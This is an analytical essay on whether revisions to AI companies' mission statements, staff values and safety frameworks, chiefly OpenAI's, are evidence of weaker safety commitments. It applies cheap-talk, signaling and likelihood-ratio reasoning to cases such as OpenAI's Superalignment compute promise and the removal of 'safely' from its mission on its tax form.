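# Whether AI companies' changes to their missions and principles are evidence of weaker safety commitments

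## What these documents are and how a revision can be evidence

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems publish mission statements, lists of principles, bans on particular uses of their technology, and rules for testing whether a new model is dangerous. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have each rewritten at least one such document while working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Critics see the changes as signs that these companies care less about safety than they did. The companies and some outside analysts call them reasonable adaptation. They disagree about how much a change in wording can reveal about a change in priorities.

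OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had to describe its mission in a yearly tax filing. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For 2024 it gave its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", dropping both the word "safely" and the clause about financial return. Whether this changes OpenAI's obligations depends on what kind of document a mission statement is.

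### Six kinds of document

The table runs from the documents with the weakest hold on a company to those with the strongest.

| Document | Who can change it | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff values (the traits a company wants in its employees) | Management, at any time | Nothing outside the company |
| Mission statement (what the organisation exists to do) | Management or the board | Criticism, if anyone can show a breach at all |
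| Principles and use restrictions (including promises not to build or sell AI for a named purpose, such as weapons) | Management | Criticism, resignations, lost customers |
| Safety framework (rules that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards) | Senior executives, sometimes with the board | A possible fine in California, scrutiny from the EU's AI Office, criticism elsewhere |
| Certificate of incorporation (the founding legal document, on file with a state) | The board and the shareholders, by vote | Shareholders can sue |
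| Agreement with a government | Both parties together, if it binds | Whatever the terms provide: a court order, a penalty or nothing |

These documents can be ranked only roughly by how firmly they bind a company. A mission statement sets an aim and usually forbids nothing specific, so outsiders can hardly show that a company has broken it. A single contract is enough to break a ban on weapons work, but the company can withdraw the ban as late as the day before it signs.

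Companies used to have only their reputations at stake in following their safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to an analysis from the California Assembly. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer may also rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Amending a rule is therefore much cheaper than breaking it, so a company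 that foresees trouble with a rule will sensibly amend it first, and breaches may be rare.

Breaches are also hard to prove. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the highest score was 34%. Most frameworks hedge the promise to pause development with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so it is unclear what would violate it. Executives also usually keep the final decision.

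A certificate of incorporation is harder to alter, since the directors cannot do it alone. Some AI developers are or have been public benefit corporations, for-profit companies legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside their shareholders' interests. In Delaware, though, generally only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so if they like a company's new direction, the public that the purpose is supposed to benefit has no obvious way to object.

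Agreements with governments belong in the last row only when they are binding. Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments on AI that the White House first announced in 2023. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), only one of those commitments, on public reporting, gave the public a way to check whether a company had acted on it. Voluntary promises that the public can't check rank below a safety framework that California can enforce, even when they are made to the White House.

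### A weaker promise and a lower priority

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in which it committed to having outside red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weak points) test its safeguards. As Stelling and colleagues record, the August version had no such commitment. xAI wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Whatever xAI's motive, this is a weaker commitment, because the framework no longer gives readers grounds to complain if no outside test takes place.

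xAI weakened its safety commitments by deleting a specific promise, but the deletion is only partial evidence of how much the company cares about safety. A company can make its internal safety practices stricter while removing detail from its public documents, or do the reverse. How much the deletion shows about xAI's priorities depends on which explanation for it is most plausible.

On the weakening reading, the company gave safety less priority and then changed the text to match. On the adaptation reading, the priority stayed the same, but a new law, a better test or a rival's release made the old wording a poor fit. On the correction reading, the old text never described the company's real priority, and the revision makes the text match how the company already behaved.

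People tend to forget that a revision can correct a document that never matched what the company did. Sociologists of organisations call a gap between the formal structure an organisation displays and the work it does "decoupling". If an AI company's principles were decoupled from its work from the start, a revision reflects badly on the company but is not evidence that its commitment to safety has declined. Critics who think a company has abandoned safety and critics who think it was never committed disagree about the past, but they may agree entirely about what to expect next.

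It can also be hard to tell weakening from adaptation. Suppose a company drops a safeguard because its competitors do without it. The company can argue that it values safety as much as before, but that keeping the safeguard now puts it at a greater disadvantage. Even if that is true, a company that drops safeguards whenever the disadvantage grows gave safety a lower priority than its original document suggested, and a reader who took the promise to be unconditional has learned that it wasn't.

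### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker can make or break it without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver whose action affects them both. When their preferences differ somewhat, the sender in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. The more alike their preferences are, the more information the messages can convey.

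A standard version of the model, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, works through, shows how little may get across. Applied to AI companies, let $\theta$ be the weight a company really gives to safety, anywhere from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The public wants to extend trust equal to $\theta$. The company wants trust equal to $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants. With two possible messages, a company on the boundary between them must be indifferent between the two levels of trust they earn, and that condition puts the boundary at

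$$\theta_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the boundary is 0.3. Companies below it send the modest message and get trust of 0.15, the middle of their interval. Companies above it send the flattering message, "We take safety seriously," and get 0.65, up from the public's initial estimate of 0.50, whether they are at 0.31 or 0.99. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and the public learns nothing from any message. Game theorists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible in cheap talk, even when the parties' interests are close.

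A company that deletes a flattering statement is either tidying up or responding to a problem the statement has begun to cause, such as a legal risk, an argument with staff or an awkward contract. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Company documents fall at various points in between. A deletion can therefore be more informative than the original sentence was, provided there is some reason to think that keeping the sentence had become a problem for the company.

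Acts can carry information that words cannot. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains this with education. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Schooling of amount $y$ costs a less productive worker $y$ and a more productive worker $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't enrol if $2 - y^* < 1$, and more productive workers do if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Schooling therefore sorts the two groups perfectly for any $y^*$ between 1 and 2, even though it makes no one more productive in the example.

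Schooling sorts people because it costs some of them more than others. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Likewise, an expensive safety measure is a costly signal only if a company without the claimed priority would be unlikely to pay for it. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how selected partners got access instead, so that defenders could prepare. A company indifferent to safety would have had less reason to give up the sales from a public release. However, fear of liability could have led such a company to the same decision, and the limited release brought Anthropic goodwill. The decision is therefore evidence that Anthropic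 prioritizes safety, but weaker evidence than the lost revenue alone would suggest.

Public promises can be costly signals as well. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, lists "tying hands" among four kinds of costly signal for AI: the speaker commits in front of an audience and will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. (The other kinds are costs sunk at the start, costs that fall due in instalments, and up-front costs that later conduct can offset.) A revision is a chance to see whether the company does suffer. If it withdraws a pledge and loses no staff, customers or legal standing, the pledge never bound it very tightly, and its next pledge deserves less trust.

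### How far a revision should move a reader

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how much more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A reader multiplies it by the odds held beforehand to get the odds to hold afterwards. With $W$ for the weakening reading and $E$ for the revision,

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(\text{not } W \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid \text{not } W)}.$$

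Here "not $W$" lumps adaptation and correction together.

The following numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a company's priority on safety has fallen, and the company then swaps one vague phrase about safety for another. If such an edit has probability 0.6 when the priority has fallen and 0.4 otherwise, the ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the reader should put 60% on weakening. Now suppose a company deletes a ban and then does the thing it had banned, which has probability 0.3 if the priority has fallen and 0.03 otherwise. That sequence is rarer than a vague edit even at a company whose priority on safety has fallen, but the ratio is 10, so the reader moves from even odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%.

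The result also depends on where the reader starts. Someone who began at 20% would end at 27% after the vague edit and 71% after the broken ban. In practice, most of the disagreement is about the 0.03, the probability that a company with undiminished concern for safety would have broken the ban. The company's defenders will argue that such a company would quite often have done so, for example because a government asked for help or rivals had already moved. If they can justify raising the figure to 0.1, the ratio drops to 3 and the 91% to 75%.

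### Several revisions, one cause

Critics often present revisions as a list, and a long list feels conclusive. Five vague edits at a ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 7.6, or 88% from even odds, which is nearly as damning as the broken ban. The multiplication is only legitimate if each edit is news to someone who knows about the earlier ones. For a second edit $E_2$ after a first edit $E_1$, the right ratio is

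$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, W)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{not } W)}.$$

Suppose a nonprofit becomes a business and its lawyers revise all its public documents in the same month. After seeing the first edit, we would expect the second whether or not the organization's safety commitments had weakened. The second edit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader's estimate should stay at 60%. The conversion may itself be evidence of something, but it should be counted only once.

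The same difficulty affects statistics about revisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. Developers had published some account of their changes for eight of these revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Those changes are not all independent, since one drafting team can alter forty clauses at once. Zhu also compared companies that narrated their changes with companies that itemised them, treating each revision as the unit of analysis. The comparison showed an eight-point gap, but eight revisions were too few to distinguish it from chance.

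Different companies aren't independent of each other either. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to weigh its risks relative to those its competitors are already creating. Stelling and colleagues point out that under such standards, when one company lowers its bar, the baseline drops for the rest. If two companies loosen their frameworks in the same year, they may both be responding to the same competition.

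### Which revisions anyone hears about

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed while reading OpenAI's tax form that the word "safely" was missing from its mission statement. Claims Journal (2026) ran Ebrahim's article, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had "removed all safety language from its mission statement". These reports amount to one observation, not two. OpenAI also used the phrase "safely benefits humanity" in the same form to describe its activities for the year, but that is much less newsworthy.

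This kind of selection weakens evidence by an amount that can be calculated. In another made-up example, a company has ten public documents. Each has a 20% chance of losing a safety phrase in a given year if the company's priority on safety has fallen, and a 10% chance if it has not. If a document the reader picked in advance loses a phrase, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. But if the edits are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten documents loses a phrase is 89% if the priority has fallen and 65% if it has not. News that the company has dropped safety language from at least one document therefore has a ratio of only about 1.4.

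Outsiders can also miss weakening, because reporters watch the short, famous texts and a lot of it happens in long technical ones. Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing framework commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. In their own accounts of the changes, companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings, by a strict standard that required them to make clear both what changed and in which direction. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included a number, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020–2024. The next version had only "historical rates", and the company's announcement described its thresholds as sharper.

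Zhu's figures need some care because language models did the first coding and all the reliability checks, with no human coder independent of Zhu. The three-quarters share of weakenings also leaves out 173 entirely new commitments, and counting those as strengthenings lowers it to about 48%. Still, the coverage seems to give too much weight to changes in well-known words and not enough to the removal of numbers.

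### Four tests

The same tests apply to every case, starting with how specific the old text was. A specific promise gives a company more to retract, and deleting it is harder to explain as routine editing. A company that never promised anything definite cannot visibly retreat, so comparisons between companies have to consider how much each originally promised as well as whether its commitments became stronger or weaker.

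If a company doesn't announce or explain a change, that fits weakening only somewhat better than the alternatives. The people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind, and they can miss others without meaning to hide them. Explanations are also mostly weak evidence, since a capable communications team can write a good one whichever of the three readings is true. They are stronger evidence when they include something outsiders can check, such as the event that prompted the change or the condition under which the old rule would return.

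A third test is what replaced the old text. If the new text serves the same purpose, that suggests the company was adapting its commitment rather than weakening it, particularly if the new document binds the company at least as strongly as the old one. A promise that moves from a safety framework to a blog post loses most of its force even if the wording stays the same.

A company's conduct after a revision is usually the strongest evidence, because conduct requires sacrifices that wording does not. (Researchers have studied whether stated values predict conduct in general.) If a company deletes a ban and soon does what it had banned, that is the high-ratio evidence described in the worked example. If it keeps up the old practice for years after deleting the rule, it has at most given itself the option to change course. If the company was already ignoring the old text before the revision,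 the revision is best read as a correction, and more of the same conduct afterwards would not show that safety had become a lower priority.

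## OpenAI's 2023 change of staff values to "AGI focus"

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI replaced all of the "core values" for staff on its careers page and put "AGI focus" at the top of the new list. Matsakis (2023) reported the change for the news site Semafor on 12 October, in *OpenAI has quietly changed its 'core values'*. The Internet Archive had saved the old list on 25 September, so OpenAI made the switch within those 17 days. The old values had been on the page since at least October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, when it listed the same six in almost the same words.

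OpenAI gave no public explanation at the time and did not immediately reply to Matsakis. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’*, Business Insider spotted the edit first. The Independent asked OpenAI whether it was changing direction but printed no answer.

The table pairs each old value with its nearest successor, following the matching by Business2Community, a business news site. The descriptions condense those in OpenAI's March 2023 careers page, *Join us in shaping the future of technology*, and its replacement, *Core values*.

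| Old value | Nearest new value |
|---|---|
| Audacious: make bold bets, go against established norms | AGI focus: build safe, beneficial AGI and nothing that doesn't help with it |
| Thoughtful: consider the consequences of the work, welcome diverse thinking | None |
| Unpretentious: don't shy away from "boring work" | Intense and scrappy: work hard and urgently, often on unglamorous things |
| Impact-driven: care about real-world uses | Make something people love: improve people's lives through products |
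| Collaborative: work across teams | Team spirit: work across teams, with goals "perfectly aligned" |
| Growth-oriented: learn from feedback | Scale: "When in doubt, scale it up" |

Some of the old values match the new ones only loosely, but "Thoughtful" has no counterpart among them. Under that heading OpenAI had written, "We thoroughly consider the consequences of our work and welcome diversity of thought." Under "AGI focus" it wrote that it was "committed to building safe, beneficial AGI" and that "Anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope."

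None of OpenAI's six old values mentioned safety. In March 2023 the word "safe" appeared only in the careers page's introduction, which referred to "safe and beneficial AI systems". The 2023 revision moved the word into OpenAI's first value, so anyone counting safety words would have to score the revision as an improvement.

That seems too generous. "Thoughtful" told employees how to work, and someone who takes it seriously might hold up a project. "Safe" in the new list describes the AGI that OpenAI hopes to end up with, which is compatible with any amount of hurry along the way. Business2Community also thought "When in doubt, scale it up" a risky motto, because it favours pushing ahead under uncertainty. (It may only have been engineering advice. OpenAI had done very well out of making its models bigger.)

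Al-Sibai, in *The Ever-So-Ethical OpenAI Just Replaced Its “Core Values” With Completely Different Ones*, asked whether values that a company can replace so easily were ever core values. If they weren't, the change may have corrected the list rather than weakened a commitment, and later events give this reading some support. By March 2026, according to a copy of the careers page in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Careers Page*, OpenAI had replaced the list again, with "Humanity first", "Act with humility", "Feel the AGI" and "Ship joy". The word "safe" was in the page's headline but not in the values, much as it had been before October 2023. Replacing one vague list with another is very weak evidence of any change in OpenAI's safety commitments, whether stronger or weaker.

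### The promise of computing power

Three months before it changed the values, OpenAI made a much more specific promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, announced a new team to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI trained its models partly on human judgments of their output and expected this method to fail once the models were too capable for people to judge.

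The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

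The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose this hardware could do 100 units of work a year. On a generous reading, the promise was worth 20 units a year, or 80 over four years. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, the company would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units over the same period, and the promised 80 would be about 5% of the total.

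OpenAI also did not set a schedule for providing the compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could not break its promise until near the end of the four years, in 2027.

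### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team instead drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Between reassessments, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but the sources said that leadership routinely refused the team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those making the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

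The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. One source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The six sources were anonymous and described the same team's experience, so their accounts are not six independent pieces of evidence. Researchers also tend to want more compute than they get, and Kahn gives no refusal rate for OpenAI's other teams, so the refusals may reflect a company-wide shortage. But a promised fixed share is meant to protect a team during a shortage, and OpenAI's promise failed to do that if the company treated this team like any other.

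Leike made a similar complaint under his own name after resigning in May 2024, writing that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it, and staff who refused to sign risked losing theirs too. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and would fix the paperwork. Still, Leike had reason to think that criticising the company might cost him money, which makes his account more credible than an ordinary complaint about budgets.

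### The resignations and OpenAI's replies

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike gave reasons for leaving besides compute. In posts that Manila Bulletin reported, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for "quite some time" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

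Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". As Kahn describes their position, they wanted more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was then developing and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. They were claiming to adapt the company's approach to safety, and that claim deserves consideration. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took seriously the idea that safety researchers would do better inside the main research organisation than "cloistered" in their own team, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

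Several more safety researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, told the magazine that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. People change jobs for many reasons, and turnover among OpenAI's other researchers would be a useful comparison. Still, the loss of nearly half of the safety staff in a few months is hard to dismiss, because they could see far more of the company's conduct than outsiders could.

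In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, whether it would honour the 20% promise and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company was still upholding its promise to put 20% of its computing resources towards safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman posted that OpenAI would give "at least 20%" to safety efforts across the whole company, as reported in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access to Future Foundational AI* (2024).

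Altman had a point about the whole company. In July 2023 OpenAI had dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and had written that it expected many teams to contribute. Compute that went to another team working on that problem would count. However, the same announcement described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. A promise about safety efforts in general lets OpenAI count that existing work too, including spending it would have done anyway. (A recent example of such spending is the safety monitoring that, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI has added to its systems.)

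So OpenAI in effect revised the compute promise too, without calling it a revision. The new version commits the company to less, so it is better evidence of weaker safety commitments than anything on the careers page.

### Whether the new values caused or predicted any of this

The new values almost certainly didn't cause the team's troubles. Senior executives decided how much compute the team got, and they would have known the company's priorities without reading its careers page. The values change isn't needed to explain the timing of the problems either. One of Kahn's sources said that the compute problems had plagued the team from the beginning, before OpenAI changed the list. Five others said that the problems got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Both accounts could be true.

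OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, the staff rebelled, and Altman was back within days. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, lost his board seat and never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources said that he was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough political capital to win arguments about its compute. Anyone who simply compares OpenAI's conduct before and after October 2023 would therefore blame the new values for a decline that the crisis explains much better.

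The crisis and the new values may also have had a common cause. Willison (2023), in *20th November 2023*, thought that reporting in The Atlantic strongly supported the theory that Altman was fired over disagreements about whether to move fast commercially or progress cautiously towards AGI. Fast Company Middle East noted that Leike's problems with Altman seemed to predate the crisis. In 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its preparations for AGI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. NeuronFeed quotes her as saying that OpenAI was very research-focused when she arrived and that "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization." (The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.) If OpenAI was already turning towards products in the summer of 2023, the new list may have been a result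 of that turn, but it would add almost nothing to what the crisis and the compute refusals already show.

The list gave little indication of what followed. "Intense and scrappy" and "Make something people love" sound like a company about to favour products over safety, but if OpenAI had given the Superalignment team every chip it asked for, people would now be citing "safe, beneficial AGI" as the early sign. Because the list fits both outcomes equally well, its likelihood ratio is about 1. Its one explicit mention of safety was a poor guide to OpenAI's behaviour, since the company added it while reportedly leaving the team behind its most prominent safety promise short of computing power.

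The compute refusals are more informative, though they don't settle which reading is right. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that a reader starts with equal confidence in weakening, adaptation and correction, and thinks refusals on this scale have probability 0.6 if OpenAI's priority on safety fell, 0.6 if it had never been as high as the promise implied, and 0.2 if it held steady while circumstances changed. The reader should then put 43% on weakening, 43% on correction and 14% on adaptation, so the refusals count heavily against adaptation but don't help distinguish the other two.

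The timing could distinguish between the two explanations, but Kahn's sources disagreed about it. If the team was short of compute from its first months, OpenAI probably never meant the promise the way most people understood it. If the refusals became much more frequent after November, the company's support for the team weakened. Its defenders could reply that it had only lost one persuasive advocate and that its leaders cared as much as before. But if the team's compute depended on Sutskever's standing, so did the priority the company gave this work, and that priority fell when he lost his influence.

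## OpenAI's mission statement and the removal of the word "safely"

The mission statement on OpenAI's tax return has a little more force than one on its careers page. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is exempt from income tax because it exists for a charitable purpose. Every year it describes its mission on Form 990, which it files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and which is made public. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, and Altman signed the one for 2024. Willison (2026) explains in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the IRS can use the description to judge whether an organisation is sticking to its mission and still deserves its exemption.

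This legal weight is limited because a nonprofit's legal purpose is set out in its certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI can leave unchanged when it rewords the mission on its tax form. The form is also a poor guide to what OpenAI does. For 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit reported one employee and net assets of about $14 million, while investors valued the business it controlled at $157 billion. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that such forms are not well suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission, WTOP reported.

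### Nine filings, five revisions

Willison extracted the mission statement from every filing for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | Wording of the mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way is "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole"; "help the world build safe AI technology"; "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018, 2019 | The sentence about open sharing and working as part of a larger community is gone |
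| 2020 | "humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | "general-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence"; OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022, 2023 | The AI now "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Before 2024, the word "safely" appeared only in OpenAI's filings for 2022 and 2023, although Gioino (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that it was in every earlier filing. The article's own list also shows five changes, not six, because the nine filings contain six different wordings. But all eight earlier filings mentioned "safe AI technology", so critics are right that the 2024 mission statement was the first with no reference to safety.

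Outsiders probably can't infer much about OpenAI's safety priorities from the removal of "safely", since the addition of the word a short time earlier was a poor guide to the company's conduct. OpenAI added it in the form for 2023, the year in which the company reportedly began refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

Some revisions that made no headlines changed more than the removal of "safely" did. OpenAI dropped a fairly concrete promise to share its plans and capabilities openly, which outsiders could have caught it breaking. Dropping the promise may have been a safety measure, since a lab that worries about misuse has a reason to publish less. The 2021 revision changed OpenAI's stated aim from helping the world build safe AI to building and deploying the AI itself.

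### Ebrahim's case

Besides "safely", the 2024 wording omitted "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which all four previous revisions had kept. Ebrahim argues that together the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safe products.

The timing gives this argument some support. In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment. A company raising this much money has an obvious reason to stop telling the IRS that it doesn't need to generate a return. Lawsuits over deaths that the plaintiffs blamed on OpenAI's products might also have made the company reluctant to promise safety, though this is more speculative.

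The financial clause had been in tension with OpenAI's structure since 2019, when the company created a for-profit subsidiary and promised Microsoft a share of its profits, capped at 100 times the initial investment. The cap gave the clause some legal substance, because any profits above it would go to the nonprofit. The restructuring abolished the cap. The removal of the financial clause got less attention than the removal of "safely", but it is the better evidence of the two because it matched a real change in what investors could receive. But someone who already knows about the restructuring learns almost nothing more from the tax form.

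Ebrahim also argues that if the mission doesn't mention safety, it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. The strength of this argument depends on where else OpenAI's safety duties are written down.

### A sentence from 2018

OpenAI had already used the 2024 wording in its Charter, the set of principles it published in 2018. For six years it had one mission statement on its website and another on its tax form, until it put the website's version on the form. On this account, whoever prepared the form pasted in the official mission, and nobody set out to delete "safely".

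The restructuring can explain why the mission statement on the tax form changed when it did. Altman signed the form on 17 November 2025, and it names the organisation as "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc", using the name the nonprofit took in the restructuring. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had agreed with California that its nonprofit and its new company would have identical missions, so its lawyers were unlikely to want a different one on the next government form. A preference for consistency with the Charter can't explain the timing, because the Charter's sentence had been available for years and OpenAI rewrote the form's version in 2020, 2021 and 2022 without adopting it.

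The passage that Gioino presents as OpenAI's account of the changes gives no reason for editing a tax form in 2025. It begins "We rephrased our mission" and ends by asserting that the words changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". OpenAI wrote in the past tense that it "planned" to achieve the rephrased mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", so the passage reads like a history of how the founding mission became the Charter's.

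Once the restructuring was under way, OpenAI would probably have made this edit whatever it thought about safety. Suppose the probability of the edit was 0.9 if OpenAI's priority on safety had fallen and 0.8 if it hadn't. These numbers are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the priority had fallen from 50% to about 53%.

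The certificate of incorporation matters more than the form. Under the agreement with California, the nonprofit keeps the mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes that mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". This is a press release, not the certificate itself, but the office that issued it spent a year reviewing the transaction. If the description is accurate, safety was never removed from OpenAI's legal purpose, and Ebrahim's objection, though right about the one-sentence mission, is incomplete about the law.

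### The agreements with California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let a new public benefit corporation run the whole business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, have legal powers over charities. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the revised plan on 28 October, and its board chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that "The nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit" (Taylor, 2025).

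The attorneys general had attached 20 conditions, and their fullest public text is the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit and can't amend it without the nonprofit's written approval. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before approving such a change. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change. The notice requirement covers only the mission in the company's Delaware charter, so OpenAI could reword the mission on the nonprofit's tax form three weeks later without notifying anyone.

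The most important condition is that the company's board must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors would have to weigh both the mission and stockholders' financial interests.

Suppose OpenAI's directors are deciding whether to hold a model back for two more months of testing, at a cost of $500 million in revenue. Unlike an ordinary board, they can't count that money against the delay as a loss to shareholders. But they could still argue that millions of people would go without a useful product, because that is an argument about benefiting humanity. They might also argue that the revenue would pay for research that serves the mission, and it isn't clear that the rule would stop them.

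So the rule excludes a motive without setting a standard of safety, and how strict it is depends on what the mission means. A director choosing between speed and caution gets more guidance from "safely benefits humanity" than from "benefits all of humanity", which supports Ebrahim's concern about the wording. If a court accepted Delaware's description of the mission, that would restore the idea of "safely".

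The agreement also protects the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's nonprofit board formed in May 2024. The committee must stay with the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

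The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

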